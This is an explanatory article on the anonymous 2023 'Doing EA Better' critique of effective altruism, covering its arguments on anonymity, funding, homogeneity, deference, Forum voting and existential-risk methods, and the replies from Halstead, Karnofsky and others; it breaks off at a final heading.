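# "Doing EA Better": the 2023 anonymous critique of effective altruism, its reception and what followed

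## What is "Doing EA Better", and why did its authors stay anonymous?

*Doing EA Better* is an essay of more than 20,000 words, published in January 2023 on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism (EA) movement. About ten members of the movement wrote it under the group name ConcernedEAs. Effective altruists try to find and carry out the ways of doing the most good with given resources. They give to and work on causes such as global health, animal welfare and the reduction of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential). The essay's writers call themselves committed effective altruists. They argue that the movement is homogeneous, trusts its leaders too readily, neglects outside expertise and leaves its decisions to a few people whom members cannot hold to account.

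Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) is the movement's largest funder and mainly spends the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Another source of money was FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, a well-known effective altruist. He financed the FTX Future Fund, which made grants for work on the long-run future. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, the fund's staff resigned, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The authors saw the movement's surprise at the collapse as a sign of poor group judgement, but they had written most of the essay before FTX collapsed.

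### Origin and structure

Some of the authors had begun to worry as early as 2017. The essay grew out of conversations in the summer of 2022 in which, by their account, people who had separately arrived at similar criticisms learned that others shared them. About a dozen bullet points grew into a long draft. They finished what they thought was the final version on the day in January 2023 when a scandal broke over an old email containing racist remarks by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. One complaint in the comments was that critics were using FTX to push an agenda the movement had already considered and rejected. The authors replied that they had formed their criticisms before FTX collapsed, and that the collapse was then an example of the problems they had described.

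Most of the authors worked on existential risk and took most of their examples from that field. They thought the criticisms applied far more to the longtermist side of the movement than to its work on poverty and animals. (Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, or the key one.) Many had a background in the humanities or social sciences. A couple counted themselves among the "exiles" who had left the movement in disappointment or been pushed out over their opinions. Nobody paid them for the essay, and most were living on short grant-dependent jobs or on savings while they applied for more grants. They disagreed about whether certain passages went too far or not far enough, and told readers they could reject one criticism and accept the rest.

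The text has three parts. The first, on epistemics, covers how the movement forms its beliefs: who belongs to it, whom members defer to, which objections they hear and how much they trust numbers. In the second, on expertise and rigour, the authors complain that blog posts by prominent members are used in place of peer-reviewed research and that the movement neglects whole disciplines, such as disaster risk reduction. The third, on governance and power, covers donors' influence and centralised, opaque decision-making. A long list of proposed reforms follows, many with deadlines.

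The essay went up between 16 and 18 January 2023, since a digest of that week's Forum posts covers it and another member's list of possible changes linked to it on the 18th. One commenter noted a reading time of 84 minutes, and several asked for something shorter. The authors had already planned to reissue the essay in pieces. They reposted the preamble and introduction on 25 January, then the chapters on the health of the community's thinking (2 February), the meaning of "value-alignment" (7 February), homogeneity (16 February), criticism and pseudonyms (24 February) and quantification (8 March). All of these drew far less attention than the original; the most popular, on homogeneity, has 22 points. The series seems to have stopped there. The Forum's list of posts that link to the original runs to March 2026 and includes no reissue of the last epistemics chapter, on the Forum's own voting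 system, or of anything from the other two parts. The authors had also promised a post "in around a week" on Bostrom and on a controversy at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and a full-length post on the movement's historical links to reactionary thought. Neither appears in that list.

### Shallow critiques, deep critiques and money

"Doing EA Better" begins its case for anonymity by distinguishing shallow critiques from deep ones. A shallow critique proposes a technical adjustment, such as rating some intervention 12% higher than the movement currently does. It uses the movement's own vocabulary and does not challenge capitalism. A deep critique challenges the movement's basic beliefs, methods or leading figures. It may imply that people have spent years on the wrong work. Deep critiques often sound like the work of an outsider, and their politics may differ from the liberal, technocratic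 outlook common among members. The authors praise the movement's appetite for shallow critiques but say that it resists deep ones. They report that critics have learned to pretend to be deferential or stupid, and to raise objections indirectly, through questions.

"Doing EA Better" offers the distinction as an informal tool, and it is loose because it combines a critic's claims, target and tone. A critic can challenge a central belief in the usual EA style, with a spreadsheet, or make a small point angrily. One commenter asked for more examples of deep critiques, including critiques of things other than EA, before judging the claim. The same commenter recalled the blogger Scott Alexander's argument that this complaint, "open to some kinds of critique but not to others", is predictable in any debate about a movement, and that narrow, specific criticism has more force. Another reader replied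 that people may keep making the complaint because it keeps being true.

This resistance led the authors to stay anonymous because critics risk losing funding. Work on existential risk is hard to fund from outside the movement, and the authors describe Open Philanthropy, and FTX before its fall, as having an almost hegemonic role there. Prominent funders had said that applicants should feel free to disagree with them, and the authors believe that the funders meant it. But applicants cannot check this and have to judge by what they can see. *Doing EA Better* lists few deep critiques among the projects that win grants, grantmakers with very similar backgrounds and opinions, close social ties between donors and leading scholars, and grantmakers who publicly dismiss scientific work because its authors are not "value-aligned" enough. The funders also know one another, so someone who admits to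 heretical views on one application may lose every funder at once. Many members also get their friends and sense of identity from the movement, so they may lose more than funding. The authors conclude that for most people the only robust strategy is to keep quiet.

This argument holds even if no funder is vindictive. Even a small chance of retaliation can silence an applicant who has a lot to lose and no independent funder to fall back on. The silence would therefore continue even if funders had a clean record. That record would show that the fear was mistaken, but correcting a mistaken fear requires a different remedy from correcting bias among grantmakers.

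### The two main exhibits

The more serious of the authors' two cases is "Democratising Risk", a paper in which Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised some of the movement's approaches to existential risk. They put it through 27 revisions and almost as many reviewers so that effective altruists would find it conciliatory enough to take seriously. Some readers still called it "combative" and "uncharitable", and some accused the pair of "courage-signalling". Cremer and Kemp said they had lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. *Doing EA Better* adds that several senior figures tried to stop publication, largely for fear of offending powerful funders, and that the affair caused conflict within the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge for much of 2021. Leaders of the movement then publicly called such work valuable but, according to *Doing EA Better*, never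 discussed its content in detail.

If senior researchers did try to block a paper to protect their funding, that is close to direct evidence for the funding argument, even if no funder intervened. But the essay doesn't name the senior figures or quote their messages. The number of revisions alone could reflect either hostility or ordinary care with a contentious text. And Cremer and Kemp did publish the paper under their own names.

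The other case is an entry to a 2022 contest in which the movement offered prizes for criticism of itself. The author, who used the pseudonym Sven Rone for fear of harm to their career, argued that effective altruists overlooked financial conflicts of interest and warned of the political and ethical risks of taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Bankman-Fried. The entry won no prize. A related comment gave several reasons to be wary of Bankman-Fried. Readers downvoted it heavily, and the commenter eventually deleted it.

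The warning proved right within months, but the story is weak evidence of punishment, because most contest entries win nothing. The authors say they have no idea how much funding worries affected Rone, and they call the case illustrative and "not a pillar" of their argument. The deleted comment is stronger evidence, because the penalty came from ordinary readers' votes, which a funder's promise can't control.

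### Halstead's objection

John Halstead, a researcher who has written at length on climate change for an EA audience, made the fullest reply. He found the movement unusually open to criticism. He and a co-author had argued that most effective altruist spending had been highly suboptimal, a claim aimed at GiveWell, the charity evaluator at the centre of the movement's global health work. He wrote that this was surely a deep critique, and that people had rewarded him for it because they thought the arguments were good. He asked which major critics, other than Cremer and Kemp, had used pseudonyms or suffered serious personal consequences for their critiques.

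ConcernedEAs answered that Halstead was badly placed to judge because he had name recognition, a position at a core organisation and mostly orthodox views. They conceded that their definition of a deep critique had neglected the critic's seniority. They also argued that a chilling effect stops people from publishing, so "of course there are few examples to point to", and offered their own essay as an example.

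Halstead called this self-fulfilling, because a group cannot publish under a pseudonym and then cite the pseudonym as proof that critics need one. He also disputed the point about seniority. Leopold Aschenbrenner had criticised the movement's views on economic growth in or around his teens and "was richly rewarded". A recent post that used interest rates to attack the movement's AI forecasts had won wide support, although Halstead had never heard of its authors. He wrote that he had seen no evidence that Cremer and Kemp had been received as they described.

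Halstead is right about the circularity. The pseudonym shows that ten people were afraid, which nobody doubted, but not that they had reason to be. However, each of his counterexamples uses the economic and quantitative reasoning that the movement prizes to dispute a conclusion about growth, charity or forecasting. They are good evidence that a newcomer can overturn a cherished belief this way and benefit from it, but little evidence of what happens to someone who attacks the conduct of leaders and donors, or who writes like a sociologist. Another commenter's example is consistent with the authors' concession on seniority, since the deep critic was William MacAskill, a founder of the movement, who had questioned the common view that the present is a uniquely decisive moment in history.

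The authors' answer also has a weakness. If published critiques show that only the well connected can criticize, and missing critiques show that everyone else is afraid, then no pattern of publication could count against their claim. The claim can still be tested, because people who have stayed silent can explain why. Several did so in the comments on *Doing EA Better*. One had "lots of things" to say but would not say them, because the project that employed them depended on EA funding and their anecdotes would identify them even if they posted anonymously. Another strongly agreed with one of the essay's statements but had never said so in public, for fear of losing access to funding and events. By contrast, a lawyer who had accepted nothing from the movement except one free book said they felt free to say anything. These few people chose to comment on a sympathetic post, so their comments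 show that the fear exists, but not how common it is.

### The funder's reply, and what could settle the dispute

Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led Open Philanthropy, also replied, writing that the organisation tries to judge applicants on what they have done and what they propose, without penalising beliefs it does not share. He thought applicants were much more likely to be refused for a lack of output, or of "proposals that fit our goals", than for an unwelcome opinion. He granted that anyone whose work suits only one funder is in a fragile position and has reason to be careful.

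Karnofsky accepted the premise about concentration and gave the kind of assurance that the authors had already said could not be enough. His phrase about goals also exposes a difficulty in the dispute. Someone who thinks Open Philanthropy has the wrong goals will tend to propose work that doesn't fit them. Even a fair funder would turn much of that work down, and to outsiders the refusals would look just like punishment.

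One user rewrote Karnofsky's comment as a series of insulting paraphrases and told him that power had made him unable to understand other people. The Forum's moderators, who had warned this user before, banned them for a month for attributing to him things he clearly had not said. The ban was for the user's manner rather than their opinion, although the authors maintain that well-known and orthodox members get away with more. Elsewhere in the thread, Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher and former grantmaker, told a different critic that he would prefer the Forum without that person's critical writing. A junior member deciding whether to sign a criticism might give Shlegeris's remark more weight than Karnofsky's.

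Several studies could provide better evidence. An anonymous survey could ask members whether they have held back a criticism, what it was about and what they feared would happen, though this would not show whether the fear was justified. To test that, someone could track the grants and jobs of named critics before and after they published, and compare those who disputed a calculation with those who disputed a leader. The most direct test would use the funders' own files. Independent reviewers could score past applications for quality and, separately, for distance from the usual views, then check whether heterodox applications fared worse than conventional ones of equal quality. The reviewers would still have to decide what "quality" means to a funder with definite goals.

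Anonymity also caused problems for the authors. Some of their claims rested on personal experience that they could not document without exposing themselves or others, so they told doubters to ask around. One commenter suspected that the account belonged to a well-known hostile critic and warned people not to write to its email address from their main accounts. The authors replied that they had placed a small bet on how long it would take for someone to make such an accusation. Another reader, who hinted at being a leader in the movement, agreed with most of the criticisms and asked what to do about them the next day. The authors answered by private message, and someone else objected that they should have replied publicly because their essay criticized opacity.

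By early February 2023, members were arguing under a Forum post titled "The number of burner accounts is too damn high". ConcernedEAs said they would probably stay anonymous until the movement sent "costly signals" that deep criticism would not damage someone's career, funding or social life. The signal they most wanted was a far wider range of opinion among the people who decide on grants and hiring, which is also one of the reforms "Doing EA Better" demands.

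## Does the movement think too much alike and defer too readily to its leaders?

The opening chapters of *Doing EA Better* rest on research into collective intelligence, the ability of a group to solve problems. ConcernedEAs think this research shows that a group's make-up and habits matter more than how well each member reasons. In their view, groups judge well when members differ from one another, junior people can speak up and be heard, and information comes from many sources. They say leaders should take turns chairing discussions and leave the decisions to the group.

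"Doing EA Better" argues that effective altruists misdirect their effort. Members train themselves to avoid cognitive biases, although psychologists doubt that knowing about a bias makes anyone less prone to it. Meanwhile the movement recruits people who already agree with it, ranks them by intelligence as if on a single scale, and trusts those at the top. Its members therefore share blind spots. The authors think this is most dangerous in work on existential risk, where researchers rarely learn from events that they were wrong.

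An illustrative calculation, not taken from the essay, shows why copying matters. Suppose nine people answer a yes-or-no question and each has a 60% chance of being right. If they judge independently, the majority is right about 73% of the time. If eight copy the ninth, the majority is right 60% of the time, the same as one person alone. If only two people copy a third and the other six judge independently, the majority is right about 67% of the time. If four people copy a fifth, those five votes are a majority, and the other four can't change the result.

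Homogeneity can do the same damage as deference, because people who never copy each other can still make the same mistakes if they took the same degree and read the same blogs. But independence does not correct bad judgement. If nine people judge independently and each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right about 27% of the time.

### "Value-alignment" and the orthodox package

Effective altruists often ask whether a job applicant or a researcher is "value-aligned". Taken literally, the phrase means that the person shares the movement's values. ConcernedEAs say that in practice it means accepting a package of views that the core institutions promote, which they call EA orthodoxy. They include in it:

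- effective altruism itself;
- longtermism;
- utilitarianism, usually the "total" kind, which aims at the largest sum of wellbeing;
- habits of thought from the Rationalists, an overlapping online community, above all giving each belief a personal probability and revising it by Bayes' theorem;
- liberal, technocratic philanthropy;
- a view of history as broadly a story of progress, as in Steven Pinker's book *Enlightenment Now*;
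- the ITN framework, which ranks causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness;
- a "Techno-Utopian Approach" to existential risk.

The last item combines several views and practices. People who take this approach define an existential risk as one that threatens a future in which vast numbers of technologically advanced beings populate the cosmos. They estimate a probability for each hazard and work on the hazards separately, usually by technical means. They tend to think that politics can do little to change the path of technology, and they will seriously consider extreme measures to protect that future. Halstead thought the label silly, since the people it describes expect technology to kill everyone.

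Only the first item follows from wanting to do the most good. An employer who selects for "value-alignment" may therefore think they are choosing people who care about helping others, when they are also choosing people who agree about ethics, history and method. ConcernedEAs say that employers and funders often prefer aligned but inexperienced people to outside experts, and that organisations are advised to keep their staff closely aligned.

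One commenter, who had worked for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours since 2014, had felt some of this. They had taken several years to accept utilitarianism, longtermism and AI safety, took Nietzsche seriously and had mostly non-EA friends. They agreed that a vaguely defined idea of alignment had "major costs", but had no better system to propose and thought the existing one might be roughly the best available.

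Halstead defended alignment because he had found it much harder to work in organisations that mixed effective altruists with other people. If one colleague wants to stop AI progress and another wants to speed it up, they will struggle to achieve anything together. ConcernedEAs accept that colleagues need some shared beliefs but argue that the movement has taken this much too far, so the two sides disagree less in principle than it seems. People with shared goals find it easier to act, but if they also share assumptions, they are less likely to notice when they are acting on a mistake. An organisation that distributes bed nets can count the nets and the malaria cases, so it can accept more of that risk than a group that is still trying to work out which dangers are real.

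Another defence, from one commenter, is that a movement with more varied views could leave the wider field with less variety. In global health, the charity World Vision spends about $1.2 billion a year, several times what effective altruists spend. A small group with an unusual method can find what larger ones miss, but it loses that advantage if it comes to resemble them. This is a good reason not to push for more varied views in the movement's global health work. It is a weaker reason in existential risk, where the movement supplies so much of the money that few others can provide the missing variety.

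### How alike are the members?

*Doing EA Better* describes the average effective altruist, whom the authors call "Sam". Sam is white, male and between 20 and 40, and he grew up upper-middle-class in Western Europe or North America. He is neurodivergent, atheist, utilitarian in ethics and centrist in politics. He studied analytic philosophy, mathematics, computer science or economics at an elite university. He spent time on the Rationalist site LessWrong as a teenager, and he eats vegan ready-meals. Several of the authors say they fit the description "eerily well". One reader objected that it was a negative stereotype with a joke at its subjects' expense.

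Another commenter checked part of the portrait against the movement's surveys. In 2020, 71% of respondents were male and 76% were white. In 2017, about 53% had studied one of Sam's four subjects. The commenter had no data on family background and assumed, generously, that half came from the upper middle class. If these four traits were independent, about 14% of members would have all of them (0.71 × 0.76 × 0.53 × 0.5). The traits are probably correlated, so the true share would be higher, but it could not exceed the 50% assumed to be upper middle class. Adding Sam's age, diet and religion would lower it again. The portrait also looks wrong about politics, since more than 60% of respondents to a 2018 survey leaned left.

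Sam is therefore a caricature, but a group can be too uniform even if most of its members differ from him in some way. The figure for degrees is the most informative, because about half the movement studied one of four subjects, and people learn much of how to analyse a problem from their training. None of the figures measures variety of thought directly, and ConcernedEAs asked for a survey of cognitive and intellectual diversity.

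### What kind of diversity helps?

ConcernedEAs originally wrote that groups benefit from diversity "along essentially all dimensions", including culture, professional training, style of thinking and age, citing a paper by Yang and Sandberg and a book by Critchlow. A commenter called AllAmericanBreakfast pointed out that the paper defines diversity as "diversity in knowledge and cognitive models". To design a better malaria net, for instance, a team would want a materials scientist and an epidemiologist instead of two materials scientists. Age or nationality would matter when relevant to the task, as it would for a team of young entrepreneurs designing a nursing home. ConcernedEAs replied that the other dimensions came from Critchlow's book. AllAmericanBreakfast had missed the book because its link was on the word next to the paper's link.

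Halstead had not read the book, but he thought much of the wider literature he had looked into was poor. He cited one paper suggesting that a group's performance depends mainly on its members' intelligence and not on factors such as gender diversity, and another listing the drawbacks of diverse teams. He also called the claim about "essentially all dimensions" clearly false. He wrote that people who make this argument seldom ask for more Trump supporters, religious fundamentalists or people without formal education, although the movement has very few of them. He considered the Catholic Church far worse at reasoning than effective altruism, although it is far more diverse.

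The authors conceded that the phrase was an overstatement and "sloppy writing", and changed it to "a wide variety of dimensions" when they reissued the chapter. They also accepted that the research is mixed, but maintained that their two sources summarized it fairly. This leaves a narrower claim, consistent with the calculation above, that a group gains from members whose errors differ and should therefore look for people who know different things and use different methods. The evidence discussed in the thread supports recruiting historians and engineers more directly than recruiting by race or gender, for which there may be other good reasons.

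Halstead then asked whether the authors wanted diversity only where it would move the group to the left. Their list of reforms does include diversity of political belief, along with class, race, nationality and gender, but these aims can conflict. One commenter cited American polling in which white men with degrees split 48% Democratic to 46% Republican, women with degrees 65 to 30, and Black voters 83 to 10. Recruiting more women and minorities in the United States could therefore make the movement more uniform by party. Another replied that party is a crude measure, because Black Democrats are only half as likely as white ones to call themselves liberal, and because people from other countries bring political traditions that Americans rarely meet. A former Forum moderator recalled dealing with a user from Uganda who wanted to criminalise homosexuality, a mainstream opinion there but an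 extreme one in Silicon Valley.

### Is intelligence a single scale?

"Doing EA Better" traces deference partly to the movement's love of numbers. It argues that people who measure everything on a single scale come to treat intellectual ability as one quantity that some people have more of. Diversity then seems unnecessary, and trusting whoever ranks highest feels natural. The same habit lets members dismiss outsiders, whom they assume to be less rational.

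Halstead replied that the single scale is a central finding of psychology. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common element the *g* factor. The authors answered that a correlation between abilities does not reduce them to one number, and that *g* has serious critics. Halstead said that *g* explains 40–50% of the variation in performance on any given cognitive task, which is a correlation of about 0.63 to 0.71. That is large for psychology, but at least half of the variation is due to other things, including what a person has studied.

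The dispute matters less to ConcernedEAs' case than either side assumed. In the calculation above, all nine people have the same ability, and the group still gains when they think independently. Diversity would therefore be useful even if intelligence could be measured perfectly on a single scale. A high *g* also doesn't make someone an authority on a subject they have never studied. ConcernedEAs point to 80,000 Hours' three-and-a-half-hour interview with Sam Bankman-Fried. People in the movement often asked him about AI safety and theories of history, although his only distinction was having made a lot of money in cryptocurrency.

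A commenter described a similar case, in which someone who controlled funding told a group that a researcher was "A-Tier", then added that they didn't know what the researcher worked on but that the person seemed really smart. Buck Shlegeris thought it reasonable to expect more from clever people, but said that they often fail at research. He wrote that anyone who praises work they haven't examined should say so, because otherwise a group can end up repeating praise that nobody has checked.

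### When deference makes sense

Some deference is unavoidable because nobody can investigate everything, and it can also improve a group's judgement. If one of the nine people in the example is right 80% of the time, the other eight do better to copy that person than to vote, though it is hard to know who that person is.

*Ingroup Deference*, an essay by a writer sympathetic to the movement, starts from the suspicion that effective altruists should defer to each other no more than to anyone else, because movements that trust their own consensus become echo chambers. Environmentalists, for example, convinced one another that nuclear power was more dangerous than most experts think. But effective altruists seem to have been ahead of most people on Covid and AI, which suggests that their consensus sometimes deserves some weight.

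The argument builds on a theorem that Robert Aumann published in 1976. Suppose two people start with the same probabilities, and each knows that the other revises them rationally, knows that the other knows this, and so on. They cannot knowingly keep disagreeing, because each would treat the other's opinion as evidence and adjust. People who do keep disagreeing must therefore differ in their starting assumptions or their reasoning, and perhaps also in their information. It is a mistake to dismiss Mark Zuckerberg's doubts about AI risk merely because Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of it for decades, knows more of the arguments. Sikh scholars know the arguments about Sikhism best, but few outsiders think this settles whether Sikhism is true.

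How far people should defer to a group's unusual belief depends on how the belief arose. Outsiders and newcomers have reason to move some way towards it if members began with ordinary views and changed their minds after research, but if members held it from the start, newcomers should move back towards what other people think. *Ingroup Deference* illustrates this with a population in which half the people begin by giving some claim a one-in-three chance and the other half give it one in two. A researcher investigates and announces a probability of one in two. She may have started at one in three and found supporting evidence, or started at one in two and found nothing, and the example makes the second eight times as likely. Someone who doesn't know where she started should raise their own estimate by only 1/54, or about two percentage points. Someone who knows that she started at one in three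 and found evidence should raise it by 1/6, or about 17 points.

This test is a better guide to which of the movement's orthodox views deserve deference than a general rule for or against deferring. Holden Karnofsky wrote in the comments on *Doing EA Better* that he, Tuna and Moskovitz had been emotionally reluctant to work on existential risks and had only slowly concluded that they mattered. If so, their change of mind gives a newcomer some evidence that these risks matter. Members who were already utilitarians when they joined don't provide this kind of evidence for utilitarianism. A movement that recruits people who already hold its views also has less of this evidence, because fewer of its members have changed their minds.

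Another commenter noted that orthodoxy does change, citing the turn towards longtermism and away from "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate. The commenter attributed these changes to powerful members changing their minds. That explanation also fits the complaint in "Doing EA Better" that everyone else follows them.

### Does the FTX failure discredit forecasts of existential risk?

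ConcernedEAs open their case with an argument from the economist Tyler Cowen. He wrote that hardly anyone associated with the FTX Future Fund saw the existential risk to the fund itself, although they were as close to it as anyone could be. He therefore doubted that they could foresee existential risks in general, which involve far more complex and distant systems.

Halstead called this "daft" because it uses one phrase for both the end of humanity and the failure of an organisation. Others cited a parody by Scott Alexander in which a climate scientist's models are judged worthless because he failed to predict a mass shooting in his own neighbourhood. Cowen's defenders replied that the climate scientist claims to know only about the climate, whereas effective altruists claim a general skill at anticipating disaster. They added that an organisation devoted to the very long term had lasted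 less than a year.

Another commenter proposed a useful scale for how far a failure should reduce trust in someone's other judgements. If a forecaster warns of a new pandemic, a record of bad forecasts about earlier pandemics would be damning, elementary errors in a statistics paper would be less so, and a poor ranking in a video game would hardly matter. The commenter put the FTX failure on a level with the statistical errors, which seems about right. The failure is evidence of carelessness about money and trust, and so a reason for somewhat less confidence in the same people's judgement elsewhere. It is almost no evidence on whether a particular estimate of the danger from AI or engineered viruses is too high or too low.

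Cowen's argument also fits poorly with the thesis of "Doing EA Better", which requires that a more varied and less deferential group would have done better. One commenter doubted that anyone would have. The Future Fund had run an open competition for project ideas, and the commenter knew of nobody, inside or outside the movement, who had used it to suggest investigating Bankman-Fried. But some people had warned about him elsewhere, in the pseudonymous contest entry and the deleted comment. Those warnings support the thesis better than Cowen's argument does, because they show that members received relevant information and discounted it.

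### Votes on the Forum

ConcernedEAs also criticised the Forum's voting system. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the total is called karma. Users with more karma cast heavier votes, and anyone can cast a "strong" vote that counts for more. The site hides comments whose score falls below a threshold. ConcernedEAs wrote that some users had 10 or even 16 times the voting power of others. A commenter said the heaviest strong vote at the time counted for 9 points.

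A comment's score can therefore mislead. A new user who sees 15 votes and a total of −5 will probably infer 10 votes against and 5 in favour. But 13 ordinary upvotes and two strong downvotes of 9 each would give the same total (13 − 18 = −5). Two established users would then have pushed the comment down the page even though 13 of the 15 voters liked it. Later readers may follow the score, mistaking two people's votes for a consensus.

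The authors wanted the Forum to give every user's vote equal weight within three months. With slightly less confidence, they also asked for separate agreement votes on posts (comments already had them), an option to sort by controversy, and an end to hiding unpopular comments. They suggested that the site occasionally move a low-scoring comment to the top.

One critic was disappointed that "Doing EA Better" had barely considered the case for weighting votes by karma. The critic wrote that a user who has earned more than 1,000 karma has a record, and that it seems fair to give that person's view more weight than that of a known troll or an account created yesterday. But karma measures how much past readers liked someone's writing. If those readers share a blind spot, the system gives the heaviest votes to people who have pleased them. As a compromise, the critic suggested capping votes at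 about four times the basic vote, which would keep some protection against trolls. Under that cap, two strong downvotes of 4 would leave the comment in the example above at +5.

A commenter from the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the Forum, replied that the question was easy to test by taking the posts that users had named as most valuable and checking whether equal votes would have ranked them better than weighted ones. The Centre planned to do basically this soon, and the commenter put the chance that the results would change the front page in some way at more than two in three. Such a test can show which system better matches users' considered opinions of posts, but it is less suited to the main concern in "Doing EA Better", which was about critical comments. The users who name the valuable posts may have the same blind spots as the voters, and neither ranking would include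 comments that people deleted or were afraid to post.

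## Did it show that the movement neglects academic expertise and overrates AI risk?

ConcernedEAs thought that people who trust their own circle too much also learn too little from outsiders. The second part of *Doing EA Better* complains that many positions members regard as solid come from blog posts by prominent effective altruists with little relevant training, sometimes written after 30 hours of research or less. Other members cite these posts, put them on reading lists and assume that someone has dealt with the topic, although the writers often never meant them to be relied on in this way.

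"Doing EA Better" approves of blog posts as a way to open a discussion, and says the movement does better than academia at letting newcomers into important conversations. It objects to funders and policy advisers relying on posts that no outside specialist has reviewed. One of its examples is "differential technological development", the idea of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Halstead pointed out that Nick Bostrom's articles on the idea had been peer-reviewed. The authors replied that they had complained of too little review, not a complete lack of it.

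Commenters disagreed about how much peer review would help. One, with a doctorate in theoretical physics, had mostly received shallow comments from reviewers. Another, from computational physics, had also learned little from reviewers, but had put far more effort into papers than into blog posts because reviewers would read the papers. The research organisation Rethink Priorities sometimes pays outside academics to review its work, which avoids the delays of journals. GiveWell had stopped asking for outside reviews, partly because it was unsure who was qualified to do them.

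ConcernedEAs also think existential risk researchers have ignored whole disciplines. One is disaster risk reduction, the study of how to prevent disasters and limit their harm. Another is futures studies, where researchers recognised in the 1960s and 1970s that numerical forecasts have deep limitations over long periods. They now often write contrasting scenarios or play out crises as games. A third is science and technology studies, which examines how societies and technologies shape each other. Most people in that field reject technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course whatever people want. ConcernedEAs find this view implicit in most longtermist work.

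"Doing EA Better" offers mostly personal evidence of neglect. Its authors knew of one young member with a background in disaster research whom others repeatedly told to move into AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend. A commenter gave a fuller account of finding the movement's research inadequate for a new longtermist job and turning to risk management and futures studies. This person spent a great deal of time trying to interest the movement's thinkers and funders in these disciplines, without success, and eventually moved partly into other work. Another commenter thought that someone close to the core organisations usually understood such topics well and disagreed with the authors. If so, other members had trouble finding out why they disagreed. In April 2024 a Forum post titled "A Gentle Introduction to Risk Frameworks Beyond Forecasting" linked to the essay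 and earned 83 points, so the subject had an audience, and many readers apparently still needed an introduction to it.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

"Doing EA Better" uses the "Techno-Utopian Approach", a term from Cremer and Kemp's paper, as its main example. It focuses on how this approach treats existential risk as a list of separate dangers, each with its own probability. AI usually comes first on the list, followed by engineered pathogens, climate change and nuclear war.

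Disaster researchers distinguish between hazard, exposure and vulnerability, which such a list doesn't separate. A hazard is something that can cause harm, such as a flood. Exposure is who and what the hazard can reach, and vulnerability is how badly it would hurt them. Suppose a river has a 1% chance of flooding each year, 10,000 people live beside it, and a flood would kill 2% of them. The expected toll is two deaths a year (0.01 × 10,000 × 0.02), and halving any of the three numbers would halve it. But an embankment helps only against floods, while better hospitals would also save lives in an earthquake or a disaster nobody had thought of.

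For this reason, according to ConcernedEAs, disaster researchers stopped concentrating on hazards decades ago. The same reasoning applies to some existential risks. A nuclear war, an asteroid and a huge volcanic eruption could each darken the sky and ruin harvests, so a way to grow food without much sunlight would help against all three. The reasoning can also apply to AI since, as ConcernedEAs put it, an AI system needs "hands" as well as a "brain" to kill anyone. They applied it to FTX too, telling Halstead that a simple mapping exercise would have shown how exposed the movement was. People could have noticed that many projects depended on a few donors without foreseeing a fraud.

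Ordinary disasters may still be a poor guide to extinction. After a flood, survivors rebuild and outsiders send help, but a hazard that kills everyone leaves nobody to do either. An intelligent adversary could also search for any remaining weakness. Prevention may therefore be worth more than resilience against such threats. ConcernedEAs accept that this could be true in particular cases, but they want researchers to show it through detailed assessment before acting on it. They go too far in adding that experience with other disasters should make people strongly doubt it, because all of that experience comes from disasters that left survivors.

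### Probabilities for things that have never happened

ConcernedEAs accept Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability given new evidence, but doubt that people can apply it in their heads to complex and speculative questions. One difficulty is that the answer depends on the starting estimate. Suppose one person gives a danger a 1% chance of being real and another gives it 20%. If both then see evidence that is three times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't, their estimates rise to about 3% and 43%. Ten independent pieces of such evidence would bring both above 99%, but people who study human extinction rarely get that many.

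"Doing EA Better" quotes Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, as saying there is no evidence that geopolitical or economic forecasters can predict anything ten years ahead. It also cites a 2020 review by Beard, Rowe and Fox, which found that every existing method of quantifying existential risk was limited or flawed, and that the most popular methods were the least rigorous. It argues that a rough figure can anchor readers, who then assume the truth is near it, and that people with little data can find numbers to justify almost anything they already wanted to do.

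A commenter who taught reasoning techniques replied that "Doing EA Better" attacked a practice that hardly anyone follows. The commenter argued that people already hold beliefs with different degrees of confidence and revise them without doing calculations. Someone who saw a rocket land in their garden would be astonished, but less so by the third one that day. Putting a number on a belief shows how confident someone is, so that others can prove them wrong. The commenter added that the experts who had confidently recommended "herd immunity" against Covid were also offering best guesses, but in words. Another commenter recalled that American intelligence agencies had partly blamed their mistake about Iraqi weapons on a failure to quantify their doubts. Tetlock's best-known work came out of the forecasting tournaments that followed.

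This defence works best for questions that eventually get an answer. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance to each of a hundred events can later count how many happened. Nobody can check a 10% chance of extinction this century in the same way. But people who call extinction "a serious risk" know no more than those who say 10%, and they may not notice that one means 1% and another 50%. The greater danger is that a funder will treat the guess as a measurement when dividing up money.

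### Ranking causes

In its common mathematical form, the ITN framework for ranking causes multiplies three ratios, which stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness:

(good done ÷ % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollars)

The middle terms cancel, leaving the good done per extra dollar.

ConcernedEAs object that the result depends on how someone frames the problem. Effective altruists usually consider climate change well funded, yet research on extreme climate scenarios gets little attention. To use invented figures, if the world spent $1 trillion on climate change, including $10 million on research into the worst cases, an extra $1 million for that research would raise the total by 0.0001% but the research budget by 10%. The narrower problem is also less important, so the two framings need not give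 different results, but each requires its own guesses about importance and tractability.

"Doing EA Better" argues that the framework also misses co-benefits, where one project helps with several problems, and "response risks", where an attempted solution creates a new danger. The framework handles tipping points badly. A campaign against a powerful interest may achieve nothing for years and then succeed all at once, so anyone who scores its tractability early on will reject it. The formula is still true by definition, and a careful analyst could allow for each of these effects, but only by adding more guesses to a calculation that already contains several.

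### Optimal and robust funding

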